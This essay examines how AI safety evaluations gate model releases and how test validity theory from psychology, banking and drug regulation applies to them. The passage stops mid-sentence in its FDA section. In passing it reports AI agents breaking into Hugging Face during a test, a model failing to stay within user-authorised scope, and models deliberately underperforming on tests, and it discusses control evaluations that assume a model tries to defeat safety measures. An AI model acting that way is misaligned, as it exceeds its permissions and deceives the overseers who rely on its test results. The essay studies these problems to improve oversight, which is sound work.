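# Validation standards for AI safety evaluations that decide model releases

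## How safety evaluations came to decide model releases

A safety evaluation is a test of how much harm an AI model could cause. It may measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, run such tests before a release. Between September 2023 and May 2024, each published a policy that links the results to a decision to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. A rule that makes this link is a release gate. The policies address extreme harms, such as help with building a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, or an AI system that undermines human control.

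Release decisions now rest on safety tests, although the science behind them is young. The British government's AI Security Institute considered the field too immature for even an independent test to certify a system as safe. It took this view in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay from before February 2025, when the institute adopted its present name.

### The parts of a test

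To measure how well a model can break into computers, evaluators often hide a short string of text, called a "flag", in a target system and tell the model to find it. They cannot let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it succeeds, so they use safer exercises that should draw on the same skill. That skill, which they want to measure but cannot observe directly, is called the construct. Someone then has to check, with help from experts in the field, that the exercise is a fair proxy for it.

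A model's score depends as much on how the model is configured as on the task. A bare language model only produces text. Evaluators can wrap it in software that gives it a command line, returns the results of its commands and lets it retry after an error, and the same model may then find flags that it would otherwise miss. Better prompts or further training can raise the score again. The effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic's safety policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. If evaluators tune their prompts on the tasks that they later score, the result can overstate the model's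 ability, so the institute used separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

Next, a grader has to score the attempt. A few lines of code can check a flag. For an open question about laboratory work, the grader may be a human expert or a second AI model that follows an expert's marking scheme. The institute calibrated its AI graders against scores from human experts.

The marks add up to a score, for example the share of flags that the model found. A score of 40% means little without a baseline, such as the results of novices, experts or earlier models on the same tasks. The final element is the threshold, the level at which the developer has committed to act. That level has to come from outside the test, from an account of how the harm would happen: who the attacker is, what stops that person today, and which obstacle the AI would remove.

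Evaluations differ in what they measure. Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best. They range from automated question sets to uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with the model's help and with only ordinary tools such as internet search. Propensity tests measure what a model does when it has a choice, such as whether it lies to a user or steps outside its instructions to reach a goal. Safeguard tests measure how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up against someone trying to get past them.

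Capability evaluations and safeguard tests are easy to confuse, but they need different configurations. Evaluators may need to break a model's safeguards to measure its capability, while a safeguard test is informative only if the safeguards are set up as users will meet them. If a model refuses a biology question in a capability evaluation and the grader marks the refusal as ignorance, the developer can get a false pass, a result that clears a model that is actually over the danger threshold.

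Evaluations can also miss problems because time is short. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Worrying or surprising results led to a second round, with manual elicitation and some expert probing. If concerns remained, the institute did several weeks of intensive work, which could include uplift studies. This approach saves effort, but a model whose problems don't show up in the automated tests never gets the more thorough ones. The institute considered it an open question how far results from a lower tier could substitute for those from a higher one.

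### The argument from inability

Early decisions to release AI models relied on the inference that a model is safe to release if it cannot do dangerous things. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article in Transformer from around the start of 2025, described this as the standard justification of the preceding years. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in the article that AI companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores.

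The inference was attractive because a model that cannot help design a pathogen cannot do so even if someone steals it, a user tricks it, or it acts on its own initiative. The developer therefore does not have to prove anything about safeguards or motives.

Models then began to score higher. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, models matched human performance within a year of the test's release in 2023. These results weakened the case that models were safe, which had rested on low scores. They didn't prove that the models were dangerous, since correcting a written protocol is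 very different from making a weapon.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted in the same article that inability arguments would fail over the next year. They at least became weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic still concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but it conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised not to rely on those judgements alone, and it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

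Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, it has to show that its countermeasures work. One approach is the control evaluation, in which testers assume that the model is trying to defeat the safety measures and check whether it can. Proving that countermeasures work is harder than proving inability, because a capability test has to find the most the model can do, while a test of countermeasures has to anticipate attackers, and possibly a model, that will look for whatever the testers overlooked. Chan thought at the time that the field was not at all ready.

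### From a score to a decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how established risk management first estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, then determines whether that risk is acceptable. Saying that a model "passed" a safety test blurs these two steps, because the test score is part of the estimate, while the decision to release the model is part of the second step. The three developers use test scores differently in deciding whether to release a model.

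OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's staff run evaluations, and the company also draws on expert assessments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November 18 post, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches outside users. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

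In August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting this framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by early December. However, its leaders have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of December 1.

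They favour perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for those limits. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each successive piece of a text, so a lower value means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Both problems would affect any limit based on perplexity.

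Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes more of the intermediate steps. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* in July. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations". It compares the results with an alert threshold, set so that the alert comes before the model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the minimum ability that a path to severe harm would require. An alert leads to closer analysis and a response plan. If the model has reached a critical level for misuse, the company adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the release is acceptably safe. An "appropriate governance function" then decides on the release. A lower set of Tracked Capability Levels triggers a lighter version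 of the process.

The framework does not specify who sits on that governance body, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, criticises the governance section as thin and the whole framework as reliant on internal judgement. The decision may also take into account whether rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker protections, so the same test result could lead to different outcomes in different months. The framework also keeps the inability argument as a written rule, under which a model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable for release. If an evaluation wrongly finds that a model reaches none of them, that model gets no safety case, residual risk assessment or review.

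Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) names four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures on its own. Internal experts write periodic Risk Reports, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight duties under the policy, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rest largely on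 self-reporting.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which evaluations would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, arguing that prespecified tests can miss new risks or trigger too early. The AI Security Institute had hoped that the results that count as crossing a threshold would be defined before testing. Anthropic is right that fixed tests become outdated, as the biology benchmarks did. But a company that chooses the decisive evidence after seeing the results can more easily talk itself into a release, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

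Other developers' policies are less complete. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with provisions on accountability, eight with conditions for halting development plans, and only seven with provisions on elicitation.

### Three decisions in September 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, placed the model at the Critical level because, given suitable tools and access, it could find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks on them in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Axios reported in *OpenAI to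 limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A capability result thus set the terms of release for everyone else. If the tests had understated Astra's abilities, OpenAI might have released its strongest hacking capabilities under weaker protections, while an overstatement would have kept useful tools from people who defend networks.

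Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5 depended on a finer distinction. The company judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. These labels appear to correspond to the first two thresholds in Anthropic's policy. The lower threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns models that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to develop a novel weapon.

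At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to keep its existing classifiers, access controls and security. At the higher one, it would extend protections at least as strong to more uses, but it recommends much stricter safeguards for the industry, ones that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. Finding that a model has not reached the higher threshold requires a demanding inability argument, because the evaluator has to show that the model cannot replace a kind of expert the policy estimates to number only in the hundreds.

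The third case was decided on the model's propensity. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model's capability does not by itself determine whether it passes such a test.

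Each of these decisions affected millions of users and involved a good deal of money. Whether Anthropic was right about CB-2 depends on whether its tests are valid for that decision, meaning that evidence and theory support its interpretation of the results. Astra's restrictions protect people only if the safeguards also hold for requests in languages and dialects that the testers did not try, so we also need to know for whom an evaluation works. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI has a failed model to repair, or possibly a faulty test, which raises the questions of what happens next and what new evidence should lead it to reconsider release.

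## Theory: what it means to validate a test for a decision

For some seventy years, psychologists and educational researchers have studied when a test score gives someone good reason to act, a question that every release gate raises. Most now hold that a test's validity depends on the conclusion or decision its scores are used to support. A vocabulary test may show a school which pupils need help with reading, but the same test may be a poor guide for an employer choosing accountants. Similarly, a low score on a biology test may support the conclusion that a model answers such questions badly without supporting the decision to release it.

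### Why nobody can validate a test on its own

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Both had served on a committee that was deciding what researchers should investigate before a psychological test was published. Tests of traits such as anxiety were the hard cases because there was no agreed outcome to check the scores against.

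Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure and a description of the conditions are enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating, but one who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs much more evidence, because a test of academic ambition might produce the same correlation. The researcher can distinguish the two explanations by working out what else each implies. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also rise with friends' ratings of how tense a person is and have little to do with career aims. They called this web of expected relations a nomological network. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and a researcher who then changes the test or the theory has to collect new data.

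They argued that users have no justification for basing "terminal decisions" on a test until there is evidence of its validity, although users may treat its results as suggestions to confirm by other means. Releasing a model without extra safeguards is not always terminal, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But it cannot recall a model it has published for download, or instructions a user has already copied.

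Later theorists extended the question from what a score means to what people do with it. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is one overall judgement of both the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. Under the method in Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), whoever proposes to use a test first writes an interpretation and use argument, which lists every inference between the answers and the decision, with the assumptions behind each. Validation then means checking that the argument is complete and coherent and that its assumptions are plausible. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, also tie validity to the proposed use of the scores.

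For a release gate, validation for purpose means showing that a test, run in a specific way, supports a specific decision about a specific model. Drug regulators have a similar idea called "context of use". The validity argument is the written chain of reasoning from the test score to the decision.

Some theorists would exclude use from the definition of validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. His distinction resembles the one in risk management between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it, a decision that expertise in testing gives nobody a special right to make.

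Psychologists set out these demands but have often failed to meet them. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown. AI developers who borrow the vocabulary of validation could easily end up with evaluations whose validity is also unknown.

### Kinds of evidence

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that one number could usually express how valid a test is for measuring a construct. Researchers instead collect different kinds of evidence, each of which can reveal a different fault.

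To provide content evidence, the evaluator defines the full range of tasks that matter and shows that the test samples it properly. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons that contained only genetics questions would leave out obtaining materials, growing an organism and keeping it stable. A model could score poorly on it and still be useful for all three.

Criterion evidence compares a test score with an outcome that people care about for its own sake. If novices assisted by models that score high on a written test complete more of a harmless laboratory procedure than novices assisted by low-scoring models, that is some evidence that the test predicts practical help. Researchers call the evidence predictive when they measure the outcome later than the score, and concurrent when they measure both at about the same time.

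Often there is no such outcome to measure, and evaluators have to compare one imperfect test with another. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests that should measure the same thing. For example, two teams might write separate sets of harmful requests and find that the same models refuse most often on both. This agreement is informative only to the extent that the second test is sound. Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not just reflect something the test isn't meant to measure. A model that refuses every question containing the word "virus" will do very well on a test of refusing harmful requests about viruses, so evaluators also need to include harmless questions about them to distinguish good judgement from indiscriminate refusal.

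External evidence shows that a result holds outside the test. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests when tested with single English messages. Its developer still has to find out whether it refuses them in a long conversation, in Swahili, or while running a program on someone's behalf.

Consequential evidence is evidence about the effects of using the test. A developer whose release depends on a refusal score has a reason to train the model to raise that score. The model may then refuse legitimate requests from nurses and students but still answer determined attackers who rephrase theirs. Cronbach and Meehl discussed a related problem in schools. If coaching raises test scores without improving schoolwork, the scores are a poor measure of intellectual ability.

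### How the theory came into AI

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas into computer science. They argued that many of the harms discussed in algorithmic fairness research come from a mismatch between a construct and how a system measures it. One of their examples is the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up the wages a claimant received within a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and lost benefits as a result. The arithmetic was right, but the designers had assumed that paydays would line up with the counting period.

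Jacobs and Wallach also use measurements of height to show why repeating a measurement may not help. When the errors average zero, as they might with a good ruler, the mean of many measurements approaches the person's true height. But people exaggerate their heights on dating websites, and men do so more often and by more, so averaging more profiles gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on AI models as graders, also distinguishes random error, a matter of reliability, from systematic error, a matter of validity. Weak elicitation causes a systematic error, so repeating the test with the same weak methods does not correct it.

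*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates four things that developers tend to conflate. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term such as "refusal of harmful requests". The systematised concept is the explicit definition chosen for the job. Instruments, such as the set of requests and the grader's instructions, put that definition into practice, and the measurements are the resulting numbers. To get from the background concept to the systematised one, an evaluator has to decide, for example, whether a model has refused if it begins with a warning and then answers, or if it withholds one step out of ten. Without a written definition, graders settle such points themselves and may do so differently. Wallach and colleagues criticise two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, because the paid workers involved had to rely on their own ideas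 of what a stereotype is.

A written definition also lets people who cannot read the code point out what the definition misses. When Wallach's group was defining text that demeans social groups, a definition based on insults and comparisons with animals would have missed the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which disabled people can point out. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes two documents for this stage, a structured specification of the concept and a worksheet for checking it. Both would belong in a validation file, the full set of documents that supports relying on an evaluation.

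Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context, and that the standard of evidence should rise with the stakes. They admit that nobody has a definitive account of what makes a measurement "sufficiently valid", and deciding this is the difficult part for release gates.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim instead of the concept. They first ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly (such as accuracy on textbook algebra), or a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The further the claim is from what the evaluator measured, the more evidence it needs. High marks on International Mathematical Olympiad problems give fair support to the claim that a system can solve textbook algebra, but much weaker support to the claim that it reasons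 like a human expert.

In *Validating Claims About AI*, the same group (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) tried this on GPQA, a graduate science test. They conclude that its 448 questions mostly support the claim that a high-scoring model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised science in general would need evidence from other subjects and open-ended questions, and they find a claim about general reasoning largely unsupported. They want developers to state, before deployment in critical areas such as healthcare, which claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the results are valid evidence for them.

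Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a test that reliably predicts an outcome can be valid for that purpose even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. Validating a release test this way would be easier, but it requires a record of outcomes. Almost no such record exists for AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks, so developers have to rely on constructs and theory instead.

### Four requirements for official evaluations

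Regulators need something more concrete than a theory of inference. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes four requirements for evaluations under European law: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability.

Internal validity means that the result is true in the test setting. Changing the wording of questions can substantially alter scores, and the paper cites an experiment in which GPQA gave noisy results over ten runs even with the same wording. The remedies, familiar from other sciences, are adequate samples, statistical tests, and proof that the model did not see the questions during training. External validity means that the result reliably indicates behaviour in other settings. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta's safety testing of Llama 3, which measured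 how readily the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users removing its safeguards through cheap further training. Because people could download and modify Llama 3, its refusals in the test were weak evidence about the risk.

Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Portability means that another organisation can run the evaluation on its own equipment without rebuilding it. Both help outsiders discover when a test's questions are badly chosen, but neither makes the test a better measure of danger. A published test can leak into training data, so Paskov and colleagues call for the secure release of data and code.

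A regulator could use the four requirements to judge whether a score is accurate, relevant and open to checking, but not to decide how much residual risk is acceptable for a release. Paskov and colleagues also place construct validity inside external validity, where it could be overlooked. A test may give the same result in every setting and still measure the wrong thing.

### A biology gate written out in full

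Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 questions about correcting errors in biological laboratory work. The developer allows the release of any model that scores under 60% without extra safeguards. The model scores 45%, and the developer releases it.

The decision depends on at least ten assumptions. Three of them come from *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024): that elicitation is adequate, that the tasks are a good proxy for the danger, and that the analysis of threats is complete. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that regulation should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts.

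| Assumption | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The grader marked the answers correctly and did not count refusals as ignorance. | Agreement with human experts; results from a version of the model that does not refuse; a reading of the failed answers |
| 2. The model would score about the same on similar questions or on another run. | Sample size and margin of error; repeated runs; reworded questions |
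| 3. The testers drew out as much ability as a likely attacker could. | Results from several methods, including further training; a record of the time, money and skill spent; an attempt by a second team |
| 4. The model did not underperform on purpose. | Training aimed at recovering hidden ability; comparison of tests that the model recognises with tests that it does not |
| 5. A model needs the tested skill to give serious help with a weapon. | Expert analysis of each route to the harm; trials of whether low-scoring models still help people |
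| 6. The developer has considered every important route to the harm. | Threat analyses by independent groups; a search for counterexamples, including combinations of models and tools |
| 7. The 60% line matches the point at which help becomes dangerous. | Scores of novices and experts; practical trials with models on both sides of the line; written reasons for the number |
| 8. The result applies to the released version and to its real users. | Tests of the final version, with the tools and in the languages that users will have |
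| 9. The model will stay under the line until the next test. | An estimate of gains from new tools and methods; a safety margin; a date for retesting; protection against theft |
| 10. The remaining risk is acceptable without extra safeguards. | The chance that the model is dangerous after a pass; the costs of both kinds of mistake; the name of whoever accepted the risk |

The second assumption is the easiest to support. With 200 questions and a score of 45%, the usual 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain a result 15 points under the line. Errors in the third assumption can be much larger. Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a security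 test. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts, which no margin of error on the original 5% would have indicated.

For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think the elicitation assumption might be justifiable, because testers only have to do better than the attackers. A developer can give testers advantages, such as a version without safety training and the freedom to train it further. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model, so an argument based on a biology test also needs evidence about computer security. When the concern is that a model might act on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, and testers would have to find the true limit of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify assuming that testers have found it.

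The fifth assumption is the one developers are most likely to get backwards. Experts tend to write questions that would be alarming if a model answered them well. But releasing a model because it scored low assumes the converse, that a model failing the questions cannot help someone cause harm. A model could fail questions about obscure laboratory errors and still help by patiently explaining a standard method, finding suppliers or organising the work. If the experts overlook any such route, a low score does not show that the model is safe.

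Writing out the validity argument also shows which defects matter for the claim being made. If the model had seen some of the questions in training, its score would overstate its knowledge, so a low score would if anything be stronger evidence that it lacked that knowledge. The same leak would undermine a claim that the model was a good biologist. Under a general checklist of good practice, the leak counts as a fault in both cases, because the checklist doesn't consider the direction of the error.

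The ninth assumption needs its own argument. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind forecasts of future models. The developer must have considered the threats that the next models could pose, chosen tests for the abilities that precede a dangerous one, and got models to show those abilities in full. Models must need those earlier abilities before they can gain the dangerous one, with a large enough gap in computing power between them. The developer must also track everything that makes models more capable and forecast accurately from it. Google DeepMind's early warnings depend on much the same reasoning. Barnett and Thiergart consider several of these assumptions impossible to justify rigorously today, especially the gap, since the earlier and dangerous abilities might appear together.

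### The gate as a diagnostic test

Even a careful argument leaves some chance of error, and medicine has a standard way to calculate it. The calculation uses the test's sensitivity (the share of dangerous models it flags), its specificity (the share of safe models it clears), and a prior, which is the probability assigned before the test result is known that the model is over the danger threshold.

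Take a prior of 10%, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and imagine 1,000 models in this position. Of these, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 70 and passes 30. Among the 900 safe models it passes 810 and flags 90. A developer looking at a pass therefore has one of 840 models, of which 30 are dangerous, a chance of about 3.6%. If the sensitivity were 95%, only five dangerous models would pass, along with the same 810 safe ones, and the chance would drop to about 0.6%. In general, with prior p, sensitivity s and specificity c:

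chance of danger after a pass = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

The prior matters as much as the test. As models improve, the next one is more likely to be over the threshold, so passing an unchanged test gives less assurance each time. With a prior of 40%, a model that passes the 70% test still has about an 18% chance of being over the threshold. Passing the 95% test reduces that chance to 3.6%, the same as passing the 70% test did when the prior was 10%. A developer can therefore greatly improve its evaluation and still get no more assurance from a pass than it did a few models ago.

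These figures are illustrative, because developers rarely know the sensitivity of their tests. To measure it directly, they would need a set of models known by some independent means to be dangerous, and would count how many the test flags. Even if the test flagged every one, they would need 59 independent examples to claim with 95% confidence that its sensitivity was at least 95%, and for an unprecedented harm there may be no examples.

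As a substitute, a developer can train a model to have a related but harmless ability, hide it, and see whether the testers find it. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar use of interventions in psychology, where a maze test picked up effects of brain surgery that ordinary verbal tests missed. A developer can also try newer methods on models that passed earlier tests. Both exercises can expose a poor test, but neither measures its sensitivity to a real threat, since planted abilities may be easier to find than ones nobody expected. If models recognise a test and deliberately underperform, the test also becomes less sensitive to the dangerous models that the gate is meant to stop.

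When a test's sensitivity is uncertain, the developer should report a range for the probability that a model that passes is dangerous. If experts can say only that sensitivity is between 50% and 95%, then with a 10% prior probability of danger and 90% specificity, that range is about 0.6% to 5.8%. The developer should have to say whether it would still release the model at the upper figure.

### Setting the burden of proof by the costs of error

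Whether 3.6% is acceptable depends on how much harm each of the two mistakes does. A false pass allows harm that extra safeguards would have prevented. A false alarm puts unnecessary safeguards on a safe model, causing problems such as delay, lost sales and refused requests from legitimate researchers.

If a false pass is R times as bad as a false alarm, releasing without safeguards has the lower expected loss only when the chance of danger is below 1/(R + 1). R must be less than 27 if that chance is 3.6%, but can be as high as about 162 if it is 0.6%.

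Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, described a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As an invented example, suppose that a dangerous model released without extra safeguards would lead to $200 billion of damage one time in twenty, and that the safeguards would prevent this damage. The expected cost of a false pass is then $10 billion. If unnecessary safeguards cost $100 million, R is 100 and the chance of danger has to be below about 1%. With a 10% prior and 90% specificity, the test would need a sensitivity of about 92%, so the 95% test is good enough for this decision and the 70% test is not. If R were 1,000, the test would need a sensitivity of more than 99%.

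Nobody can estimate precisely how bad each error is, and some people will reject putting deaths and delays on one scale. The calculation is still useful because a release decision implies some view of how bad the errors are. A developer that releases after a 3.6% chance of danger is acting as though a false pass were less than 27 times as bad as a false alarm, and it should be willing to defend that view. The company suffers most of the harm from false alarms, while people outside it may suffer most of the harm from a false pass, which is a good reason not to let the company choose R alone.

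The risk accumulates across releases. If a developer releases ten models, each with an independent 3.6% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 30%. In practice, the evaluation errors would probably be linked because the same team uses the same methods, so one flaw in those methods could let through several dangerous models in a row.

The choice of cutoff also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Lowering it from 60% to 40% would flag more of the dangerous models but also more of the safe ones. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not fit the consequences of misclassification. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found that Anthropic's first policy gave no rigorous justification for its numerical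 thresholds and had no mechanism for holding the developer accountable when it placed a dangerous model in too low a category. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but both criticisms apply to any release gate with an unexplained threshold.

### When full validation is out of reach

A developer might fairly object that nobody could complete such a file for a harm that has never happened. Experts cannot list every threat, there are no outcomes to predict, and the sensitivity is a guess. The model would also be obsolete by the time researchers had validated a test in the way psychologists recommend. Barnett and Thiergart's second paper strengthens this objection. They argue that a model's success at a task proves it can do at least that much, but failure never proves it cannot, because better methods may succeed later. They think more thorough testing of the present kind cannot overcome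 this problem.

The objection is right about certainty, but that does not justify treating a pass as though developers had validated it. They can still declare their assumptions, say how good the evidence for each one is, and decide more cautiously where the evidence is thin. Salaudeen and colleagues make the related point that imperfect tests can support narrower claims. Evidence can support the claim that a skilled team with full access spent three weeks and could not get useful help from a model, which is much narrower than the claim that the model cannot help.

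A developer can be cautious without cancelling a release. It can lower the cutoff, open the model to a few users first, keep the safeguards on for biology alone or set an early date for a new test. It can also add safeguards after a high score but not remove them after a low one. This approach fits what a capability test can establish, and it resembles Cronbach and Meehl's advice to treat an unvalidated test as a source of suggestions.

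Barnett and Thiergart go further and want regulators to stop development of high-risk systems when a developer cannot show that its assumptions very probably hold. They also believe that nobody can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous systems, so a strict version of their rule would halt much of the work at the leading companies. Some readers will think that is the right conclusion, and others will think the standard is too high. The milder rule, in which weak evidence leads to stronger safeguards, works only if the safeguards work, and evidence for that comes from further tests whose assumptions also have to be justified.

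Declaring assumptions can also become a formality. A developer could publish all ten, describe half as uncertain and still release the model as planned. To prevent this, the developer would have to write down before testing what it will do if an assumption turns out to have little support. For example, it could commit to keeping the biology safeguards on if no second team has attempted elicitation.

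## Experience from banking, medicine and hiring

Banks, drug companies, employers and testing laboratories rely on models and tests to make decisions, and they have had decades to learn how these can mislead. Regulators and standards bodies have turned that experience into rules on what to document, who checks it, and what to do when a test is found to be wrong.

### Banks and the right to object

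Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose in a recession. In 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on such models. Banks relied on it heavily for fifteen years. The agencies rescinded it and several related documents on April 17, 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes.

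The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the main parts of validation. Reviewers first assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. In outcomes analysis, they compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 5% do, the bank may have to recalibrate or rebuild it. Ongoing monitoring shows whether the model still works as customers and markets change.

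SR 11-7 also made "effective challenge" a standard term in banking, and the new guidance keeps it. The term means criticism of a model by objective experts who know enough to find its faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. An AI safety reviewer who can write a critical memo but cannot delay a release would not meet the last condition.

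Banks keep an inventory of their models and document recommendations, responses and exceptions. They normally validate a model before using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, sound practice is to tell the people relying on the model about its limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

The agencies state that the guidance is not enforceable and that departing from it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model management results in unsafe practices or a violation of law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

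The new guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". For now, banks must manage these systems under their general risk policies. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies were planning a request for information on them. The best-known American rules on model validation therefore do not cover the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic release.

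### How the FDA would judge an AI model

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), proposing a method for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It seems not to have been finalised. Davies (2026) still described it as a draft in *The FDA* in February 2026, as did Vaibhavi M. (2026) that September in an AI-assisted news item, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI Model Credibility*.

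The aim, as Faegre Drinker (2025) summarises it, is to establish that a model's output is credible for one specific context of use, with the amount of evidence depending on the risk. One of the FDA's illustrations is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. Earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants a model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. It would take seven steps:

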